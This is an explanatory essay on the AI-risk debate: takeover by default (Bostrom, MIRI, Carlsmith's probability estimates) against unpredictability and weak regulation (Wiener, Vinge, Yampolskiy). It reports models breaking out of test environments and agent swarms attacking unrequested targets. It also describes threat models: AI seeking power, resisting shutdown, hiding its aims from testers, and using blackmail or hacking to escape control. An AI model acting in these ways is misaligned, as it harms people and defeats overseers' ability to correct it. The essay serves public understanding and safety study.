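# Does an AI catastrophe require machines to take over the world, or is the core danger that we can neither predict nor regulate them?

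## What the dispute is about

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. One of the field's oldest disputes is about the danger from machines much more capable than people. Some researchers expect that such machines would take control of the world by default. Others think the central danger is that nobody can predict what these systems, or the systems they go on to build, will do, and that no adequate rules bind the companies that make them.

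The two diagnoses lead to different precautions. People who mainly fear takeover will test AI systems for signs that they gather power, and will be somewhat reassured if they find none. Those who think the trouble is unpredictability will be much less reassured, because a system that behaved well in every test might still do something nobody thought to test for.

### The terms

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. A *superintelligence*, which nobody has built yet, is an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task.

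*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system aims at or does and what its makers intended. For example, a program trained to pass tests is misaligned in a small way if it learns to tamper with them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunction, where a system simply fails. They expect occasional pure malfunctions even if researchers solved misalignment completely, because it is hard to guarantee beforehand that a system will never fail.

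A *successor system* is a later AI system that earlier ones largely designed or trained. AI companies have used models for years to write code and filter data for the next models, so this is a matter of degree. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human taking part or understanding the process. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic takes the same view in *When AI builds itself*, which adds that full self-improvement might raise the risk that humans lose control, and would make it much more important how people secure, monitor and shape these systems.

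Four terms for bad outcomes need defining, because writers often use them interchangeably. A *catastrophe* is harm on a very large scale, from mass deaths upwards, whether or not humanity recovers. A terrorist group that used AI to design a virus and killed fifty million people with it would cause a catastrophe. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent would count, even if billions of people lived on under it.

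*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagines a swarm of agents that occupies the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could still control armies, farms and parliaments after that. In a *takeover*, popularly called world domination, AI systems also gain control over the world's decisions and resources, and people cannot take it back.

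A machine takeover need not kill anyone. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler imagined a gentle one in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He expected people to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and thought the machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on human care. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the value of humanity's future lies in people governing themselves. Butler wrote that people would probably be better off as domestic animals, but ended the letter by urging his readers to destroy every machine.

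Loss of control is the least settled of the four terms. Stix and colleagues reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where people might regain control, but the one in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large panel of experts, covers only cases with no clear way to regain it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also applies the term to a system that "behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", so its definition covers both camps' fears.

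They propose a scale with three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps requiring great sacrifice; Amodei's botnet would probably belong here. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. The scale is useful for planners, but including harm in the definition makes it harder to ask whether losing control of a system must end in disaster, or whether disaster could come while people were still nominally in control.

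### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AI catastrophe tend to slide between three claims:

- **Sufficient capability leads to takeover.** Once AI systems are capable enough, they will end up in control of the world unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.
- **Catastrophe requires takeover.** If AI systems never take control, AI will not cause a catastrophe.
- **The core danger is that people cannot predict or regulate these systems.** Takeover may be one result of this, but it is not the root of the problem.

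None of these claims follows from the others. A person can be sure that very capable machines would take over and still think that cruder machines might kill millions of people first. A person can also believe that only a takeover would be catastrophic and that none will ever happen, and so not worry at all. If takeover is the default, the final outcome is broadly predictable, so a person who holds both the claim about prediction and the claim about capability must mean that nobody can predict the exact actions, or the kinds of behaviour, that would lead there.

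The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came close to holding both views. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that the machine dominance Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines improved. But his most vivid case, which involves no takeover, is a learning machine that decides when to launch the weapons in a push-button war. Fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its makers use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

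The table lists five combinations of views on the three claims, with one person who holds each. None of these people was responding to this set of claims, so their placement is an interpretation. "No" means only that the person does not accept the claim.

| Capability leads to takeover | Catastrophe requires takeover | Core danger is lack of prediction and regulation | The view in brief | Holder |
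|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Power helps with almost any goal, so the root of the danger is a wrong goal | Nick Bostrom, philosopher |
| Yes | No | Yes | Clever machines escape control, and people understand them too late | Wiener |
| No | Yes | No | Machines will have no drive to dominate, so they pose no existential danger | Yann LeCun, computer scientist |
| No | No | Yes | Nobody can fully rule out malfunctions, even in systems with the right aims | Stix and colleagues |
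| No | No | No | AI brings several separate dangers with no single root | The experts behind the International AI Safety Report |

The three combinations missing from the table are consistent, and all include the claim that catastrophe requires takeover. Someone could hold, for instance, that takeover is the default, that nothing less would be a catastrophe, and that the root problem is our inability to foresee or restrain what we build. Dropping either the forecast or the diagnosis would still leave a consistent position. But it is hard to find a writer who explicitly defends the claim that catastrophe requires takeover, which is mostly an unstated premise. LeCun, for example, moves from "machines will not want to dominate us" to "machines will not destroy us", which follows only if domination is the only way for machines to destroy us.

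### Two senses of "regulate"

Regulating AI can mean making and enforcing law, as when a parliament requires companies to test their models and an agency punishes those that do not. It can also mean keeping a machine within bounds by technical means, as an engineer regulates a boiler. Stix and colleagues recommend measures of both kinds. For governance, they list policies on acceptable uses and emergency plans that authorities can put into effect quickly. Their technical measures are testing before release, constraints on what a system can affect, and close monitoring by people and other AI systems.

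Wiener explained why regulation in the engineer's sense is harder than fitting an off switch. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about his body's position. An operator may be able to stop the machine but not learn in time that he needs to. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before finding out that he should have halted production six months earlier.

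"We cannot regulate AI" may mean that the science is missing or that the political will is, and these problems call for different remedies. A law requiring companies to install a reliable means of shutdown achieves little if no engineer knows how to build one. If engineers do know how but no law requires it, a company in a hurry may leave it out. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement supporting an international effort to develop both technical and governance tools, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

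### Where the idea of takeover came from

Butler's letter of 1863 half-jokingly applied Darwin to machines. Machines descend from simpler machines, human buyers and builders act as natural selection, and Butler thought it "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the world. The computing pioneer Alan Turing repeated the forecast in 1951 with real computers in mind. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), Turing thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. Wiener shifted the emphasis to human understanding in 1960. He pointed to programs that could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, and argued that people might not understand such machines until long after the machines had finished their work.

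The mathematician I. J. Good added the mechanism behind much of today's worry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. Gizmodo points to two passages that people who quote Good usually leave out. In one, he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. In the other, he called it the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later argued that what follows such machines is unknowable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined these ideas into a systematic argument that an AI could take over. In his account, an AI seeks power because power is useful for whatever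 other goals it has, and it may hide its aims until nobody can stop it.

### Why the dispute revived in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

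Four days later Amodei called for a slowdown himself. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the risks of stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other reason was that in OpenAI's case a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argued that a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that one able to seize the internet might exist within 6 to 12 months. His plan is first to place outside evaluators inside every leading company, then to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

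The two warnings differ more than the headlines suggested. Coxon wrote of superhuman systems that would "acquire real power and resources", close to the classic picture of takeover, and he told CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* (2026) that AI development does not look very different from "Terminator". Amodei's botnet is a loss of control well short of takeover, and when he worries about acceleration, his concern is whether people can understand and restrain AI.

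On 14 September, the Associated Press published a widely carried survey of the debate, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). It sorted most doomsday scenarios into two groups: those in which a self-improving superintelligence comes to control people, and those in which a rogue state or criminals use AI as a weapon. Wiener's war machine does not clearly fit either group, because nobody misuses it and it never takes control.

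There was no agreement on how likely any of this is. Coxon put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of when a catastrophe might come and no consensus on its probability. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous". A figure such as 10% is therefore one informed person's judgement, and there is no record of past cases to check it against.

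People who want a slowdown now disagree about how long it should be. On 30 November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomed the idea but estimated it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an agreement with China.

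## The case that superhuman AI would take over by default

Most people who expect a takeover by default rely on some version of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its best-known defenders today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, written independently of the book, makes the same case more briefly.

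The argument has four steps. First, training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose. Second, almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and is not shut down. Third, a system far more capable than people would win the resulting conflict with them. Fourth, people would then die, largely as a side effect. The argument does not assume that the machine hates people or enjoys ruling them.

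### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers build a modern AI system by training it rather than writing it line by line. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until the network's outputs score well. Nobody can tell from those numbers what, if anything, the finished system is aiming at. The score measures only behaviour, so several different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour later.

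MIRI expects an AI's aims to differ from what its training rewarded, mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored only the passing on of genes, but people did not end up caring about that. They ended up liking sweet and fatty food, among many other things, because such food used to go along with healthy eating. Then people invented junk food, which is sweet and fatty but unhealthy. In the same way, training that rewards helpful answers might produce a system with a jumble of aims that merely went along with helpfulness during training. The analogy is suggestive at best, because machine learning is, as MIRI grants, much less random than natural selection, and people can steer training in ways that nobody steered evolution.

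Developers might also pick the wrong goal, as in stories about careless wishes. MIRI worries less about this because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system any particular goal.

An AI might have goals because companies want agents that can finish long projects despite surprises, and MIRI argues that this kind of persistence is very nearly the same thing as having a goal. By MIRI's definition, a system has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, because it finds another way to win when an opponent blocks its plan. Agents with the persistence that companies will pay for would therefore also be hard to divert.

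A more intelligent machine would not necessarily see that its goal was bad. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but will not lead it to discover that winning is objectively better. The thesis concerns only what is possible, however. Intelligence and decent goals might still tend to go together in the systems people build, so this first step of the argument depends mainly on the claim about training.

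Testing is of limited help because a system with bad aims and enough understanding of its situation would behave well until bad behavior could succeed. MIRI compares testing such a system to judging whether a candidate for high office would abuse real power by watching how he uses power in a board game when he knows he is being watched.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

An AI whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more of them with more computers. It would prove none if its makers shut it down, and very few if they retrained it to write poetry. A sufficiently capable planner with this goal therefore has reasons to gather computers and to resist shutdown and retraining, even if it has no survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to goals such as making money or curing a disease, and Bostrom called the general pattern instrumental convergence.

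Carlsmith uses this step to explain why such a failure would differ from an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist cleanup, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it and might be cleverer than they are. Some philosophers deny that an AI will seek power just because power would be useful to it, and the theorems on the question hold only under particular assumptions.

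### Why the machine would win, and why people would die

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and never sleep. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects this nation to defeat humanity through better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century.

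MIRI acknowledges that thinking ten thousand times faster does not mean inventing ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but it argues that good thinkers can get by with fewer experiments. Space probe designers plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is so expensive, whereas software developers test several designs a day because their tests are cheap. A very fast mind could plan and simulate as carefully as the probe designers do for every problem. It could also conceal its abilities and prepare several attacks at once, only one of which would have to work.

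The deaths then follow in several ways. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could put the same matter and energy to other uses. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which gives the first one a reason to remove them. Even an AI with nothing to fear from people might cover the planet with self-replicating machinery that produced enough waste heat to make it uninhabitable within months. MIRI compares us to crabgrass on a building site, which builders clear without having anything against it.

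Butler found the comparison with horses reassuring, but MIRI takes it as a warning, because once people had cars they stopped needing most of their horses and turned the surplus into glue. Economists sometimes reply that a stronger party still gains by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI points out that this argument fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking what the weaker one has.

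The claim that AI would kill everyone is the most speculative part of the argument, and Carlsmith's version does not depend on it. He thinks an AI might harm people on a large scale if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. But he also thinks it could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the argument into premises and gave each a probability, which makes it much easier to see where people disagree. The "strategic agents" in the table are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true and covers the period up to 2070. The last two columns are products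 of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | Final total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than agents that would but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
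| 4. Some agents in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5%. Changes to premises 3 and 5 could increase it the most, because Carlsmith doubts them most. Raising the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 80% would double the result to 10.3%, and cutting it to 10% would reduce the result to 1.3%.

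He doubts premise 3 partly because ordinary testing should expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them, unless the systems successfully deceive their testers. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human power. People might well get the problem under control at that point.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true in late 2026 than they did in 2021, since companies now compete to build agents that plan and act. Setting both to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other estimates gives an overall probability of 9.9%.

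Changing only one probability in the table could raise the total to at most 12.8%. If all six premises were equally likely, each would need a probability above 98% for the total to reach 90%. Someone who is nearly sure of takeover must therefore disagree with Carlsmith about several premises or reject his way of dividing up the question.

An appendix to Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* shortens his argument to three premises: that people can build strategic agents by 2070 (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and that the dangerous ones people put to use then disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, about the same as his longer version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes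 to 77%.

Soares's view of timing alone would raise Carlsmith's total to only 6%. His view of how hard safety is would alone raise it to 12%, and his view of what happens after dangerous systems are in use would alone raise it to 22%. So they disagree most about whether misaligned AI systems could beat everyone else once people are using them.

Soares also suspects that his own 77% is too low, because long chains of premises mislead people. They hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. They also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when judging later ones. Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds that his own total is a lower bound, since a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises failed. For example, someone might build dangerous agents out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

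He does not treat the 5% as a measurement. When he used low and high estimates in the same calculation, he got anything from about 1% to 40%. He adds that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it, which may have biased him.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. By late 2025 he had taken a job at Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which gives his personal views, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at "significant (read: double-digit)". That figure has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises. It is therefore not a straightforward update of his first estimate, though it is clear enough that he has become more worried.

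### How automatic is "automatically"?

Popular accounts often describe superhuman AI as "automatically" taking over. The argument doesn't require anyone to decide on a takeover, so the word is accurate in that sense. But only some of the people who make the argument think takeover is certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to this view, as their title suggests. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in aggressively and soon. Soares's figures are consistent with this, since his two estimates other than timing multiply to 90%. The same calculation with Carlsmith's figures gives 7%. But even MIRI's claim is conditional. It applies to superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and understanding, and MIRI thinks a worldwide halt to development could prevent the disaster.

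Bostrom made a weaker claim, which Betz (2017) reconstructs in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* as the central thesis of Bostrom's book. The thesis is that an explosion in machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of such an explosion. People might still prevent a default outcome, and "plausible" weakens the claim further.

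Many others consider takeover a serious possibility but not a likely one, and Amodei's position is somewhere in the middle. Individual estimates also vary widely. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, as putting the risk above 50%. Jan Leike, who led work at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, put the risk between 10% and 90%.

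People can also accept most of the reasoning without being nearly certain of the conclusion. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the book's first two parts as the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. The reviewer was still not persuaded of the thesis, because the book doesn't answer counterarguments the reviewer considers crucial.

### Speed and decisive advantage

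Much of the gap between 7% and 90% comes from disagreement about how quickly AI would pull ahead. Bostrom's book introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other means big enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), his case for doom as the default outcome rests partly on a "first mover" thesis, that the first superintelligence could get such an advantage by being first.

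If AI goes from slightly better than people to vastly better in a month, a project two weeks ahead of its rivals has an enormous lead, whereas two weeks mean almost nothing if the same progress takes twenty years. Fast progress also leaves people less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, so they may get only one chance to build the system safely.

A decisive advantage is central to Soares's thinking. He expects that an AI could get one by thought alone, for example by working out how to design microscopic machines that spread undetected into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. He also expects such abilities to arrive suddenly, because an AI that got 90% of the way to understanding how these machines would behave would end up with machines that don't work rather than machines that are 90% as deadly.

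Carlsmith doubts that a takeover would be sudden. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of improvement. He also told Soares that without exotic nanotechnology or biotechnology, and without nearly unlimited hacking ability, it is harder to explain how a sudden takeover would happen. Soares answered that those abilities, together with tricks of physics we do not yet know, are easily enough to support the argument.

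Carlsmith argues that serious risk could arise without fast progress, a break with past trends, one actor far ahead of the others, or an AI that improves itself. He treats these as separate ideas, although people often lump them together.

He compares humanity's possible future to the position of chimpanzees today. No single person or government rules the world, but chimpanzees have lost any say in what happens to it. In the same way, many AI systems of similar ability, competing and sometimes cooperating with one another, could leave people without a say. He thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth, and neither condition requires a sudden leap in AI ability.

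Slow progress does give people warnings. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that weaker systems might lie, break out of test environments or gain access to resources without permission, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the summer of 2026. He expected such incidents to help and thought a bad enough one could lead to new laws, international agreements or even bans. Nuclear accidents, for example, held back nuclear power in several countries.

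He gives several reasons not to count on it. Developers may train away the behaviour they can see and leave its cause in place. If they punish a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only lies that nobody catches. More capable systems will also be better at judging what they can get away with, so incidents may become rarer while the danger grows. Some companies or countries may also carry on regardless, as they have with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were beginning to form a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

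### Factories, power plants and soldiers

All of this assumes that very high intelligence can be turned into power over the physical world. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has disputed that since his 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He argues that controlling the world also takes workers, infrastructure and raw materials, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these.

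Lee's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that a new kind of bomb was possible. Szilard could not build one alone and become the most powerful man on Earth, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Einstein to sign it. The resulting project employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the bombs. An AI with a brilliant weapon design would also need helpers, who would have to work for months or years and keep the secret from their families. Lee doubts that a machine with no friends and no face could inspire such loyalty.

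Lee also thinks an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself, because technicians constantly have to repair data centres and power grids. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, and so would any AI running on it. In 2023, Lee argued that robots could not do this work instead, because there were too few of them, they lacked the dexterity for most repairs, and they needed people to repair them too. He expected this part of his case to weaken as robots improved.

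The usual reply is that software can act in the physical world by directing people and machines. Soares points out that anyone with an internet connection can obtain money anonymously and hire strangers for physical jobs, including making biological molecules to order. These workers need not be loyal to an AI or even know they are working for one. Carlsmith adds that an AI could pay people, make them promises, or persuade or blackmail them, and could hide behind a shell company or pretend to be human. It might also hack into, or buy access to, factories, vehicles and weapons that computers already control.

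This answers the point about conspirators fairly well, since most employees do not know what their work is for. It does less to answer the point about scale. A factory for advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars and takes a long time to build, and Carlsmith himself says that large industrial projects are hard to hide. Hiring people also does not help an AI that intends to kill them all soon afterwards. It would need robots to replace the technicians first, or a reason to let them live. So the objection is strongest against a takeover within weeks that ends in extinction, and much weaker against one in which AI gains control first and people die later or not at all.

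Lee extended the objection in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and start designing new forms of life. But in the book's early chapters they argue that people cannot predict what training will produce, because some processes are too complicated to foresee however clever you are. Lee thinks the same is true of living things, wars and elections. If so, a superintelligence would also have to experiment and wait for the results, and it would make mistakes.

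He adds that people would have AI on their side. The first superhuman system would probably be only slightly better than the best humans, and rival laboratories would have something similar within months. The contest would then be between the best AI and people advised by the second-best. This is a good reply to the scenario of a single superhuman AI against people with no AI help, but it assumes that the second-best AI gives honest advice. If every laboratory trains its systems in much the same way, a flaw in the method could affect all of them, which is the situation Carlsmith worries about.

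Lee does not rule out a takeover. He thinks it would become more plausible once robots did a large share of physical work, but that this would take decades, giving people plenty of time to change course. He advises keeping critical systems off the internet and under the control of workers on site, and being careful about how many robots and military drones we build.

Carlsmith doubts that kind of advice mainly because people may not want to follow it. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keeping them locked in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and make their users rich. Even people who knew the danger would find it hard to leave them locked up during a pandemic, and anyone who refused their help would lose ground to competitors who accepted it. Factory owners would likewise ask an AI in that position to run their factories, so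 it would not need to seize them.

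## The case that unpredictability is the core danger

Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and Lee disagree about how a contest between people and machines would end, but all three think it is worth forecasting. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that forecasting would fail once people created greater-than-human intelligence. He called this event a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded". He expected it within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

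Vinge drew part of his evidence from his fellow novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will do, and they used to set its most fantastic results millions of years ahead. By 1993, Vinge wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was close. He could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, or even a day or two.

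Vinge distinguished between a mind that thinks like a person but faster and a mind that thinks better. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years. Given enough time, people could probably follow the reasoning of a fast but human-like mind. A mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's might act on ideas that we would never have.

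Vinge still predicted some of what lay behind the wall. He expected progress to speed up, machines to build still more intelligent machines, and competition to defeat any law against building them. He also thought human extinction was possible. So he must have meant that only the detailed course of events was unknowable. He compared the builders to people starting an avalanche, who can choose where to nudge the snow but may not know which nudge is right.

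Later writers make narrower claims. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence's exact actions. Amodei worries that nobody can predict which kinds of behaviour training will produce. The second claim matters more for safety, because people can accept a machine whose next move they cannot predict if they know it will never do certain things.

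### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction, which comes to four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
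3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 is doubtful, because predicting a decision does not obviously require the ability to make it unaided. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict every move of a chess program that contains no randomness by running an identical copy on the same positions, even though they could not find those moves alone. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy did the predicting, but a limit on unaided people does not apply to engineers, who can use computers. The more serious problem with this method is that running a copy of a dangerous system is safe only if the copy cannot do harm.

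People can also follow many plans they could not have invented. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a student can check in an afternoon. If a superintelligence had to publish its plan before acting, and did so honestly, people could predict what it would do next. The hard part would be making sure the published plan was the real one.

Step 3 works only if the person can predict every decision. Someone doesn't have to be superintelligent to predict that a superintelligence trying to answer correctly will say that 91 is not prime. The proof could establish at most that no unaided person can predict everything such a machine does. Yampolskiy largely accepts this, since he says that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible.

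Even if a proof of unpredictability were sound, people might still be able to guarantee a limit on what the machine does. Few people can multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their heads, but everyone can be sure that the product is even if one of the numbers is even. Similarly, an engineer who cannot predict a chess program's moves can use a simple second program to reject any illegal move, which guarantees that the chess program never plays one.

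Guarantees of this kind are much harder outside arithmetic and board games. Vinge imagined people locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Vinge thought that the prisoners, given what felt to them like years, would almost certainly come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Yampolskiy cites work by MIRI on a similar problem, in which a machine wins by using facts its keepers do not know. The rules of chess specify everything that can happen on the board, but nobody has a complete set of rules for human psychology. A guarantee about the real world therefore depends on how well the people making it know the ways around it.

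Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observer has to revise their beliefs after seeing what the system does. As a rule of thumb, he expects the surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the observer. But the setting also matters. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would surprise hardly anyone, because the game has so few possible moves.

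Yampolskiy's best real examples are game-playing systems such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Their developers knew the systems would try to win, but not which moves they would make. Critics reply that the outcome can be predictable even when the moves are not. Yampolskiy partly relies on a similar prediction, since he holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. He is therefore closer to Bostrom than to Vinge on whether we can predict the kinds of behaviour such agents will show.

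### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a particular word. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. "Never harms anyone" looks like such a property, so the theorem seems to rule out checking whether an AI is safe.

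If we had a perfect checker for whether a program ever launches a missile, we could use it to find out whether any given program eventually finishes. We would seal that program off from the launcher and write a new program that runs it to the end and then launches a missile. The new program would launch a missile exactly when the sealed one finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for all programs, so the perfect checker can't exist.

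But engineers only need to check the programs they intend to run, and they can build those programs to be easy to check. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that a fixed program for noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

A checker may also sometimes answer "don't know". An engineer could then refuse to run any program the checker had not cleared. This would be consistent with Rice's theorem, but the engineer would also reject many harmless and useful programs. Vinge raised a similar objection to building rules into a machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models.

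Today's AI systems are hard to verify for more ordinary reasons. Nobody designed their billions of numbers to be readable, and there is no precise definition of harm to check them against. A typical language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so that calculation always finishes. Rice's theorem matters more for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because no checker could correctly judge every program it might write. People could still let the agent run only programs that a cautious checker had cleared.

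Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he reasons that anyone who solved it could handle the easier ones. This is reasonable, but easier cases may still be solvable even if the hardest one is impossible. He leaves the easier cases for future work.

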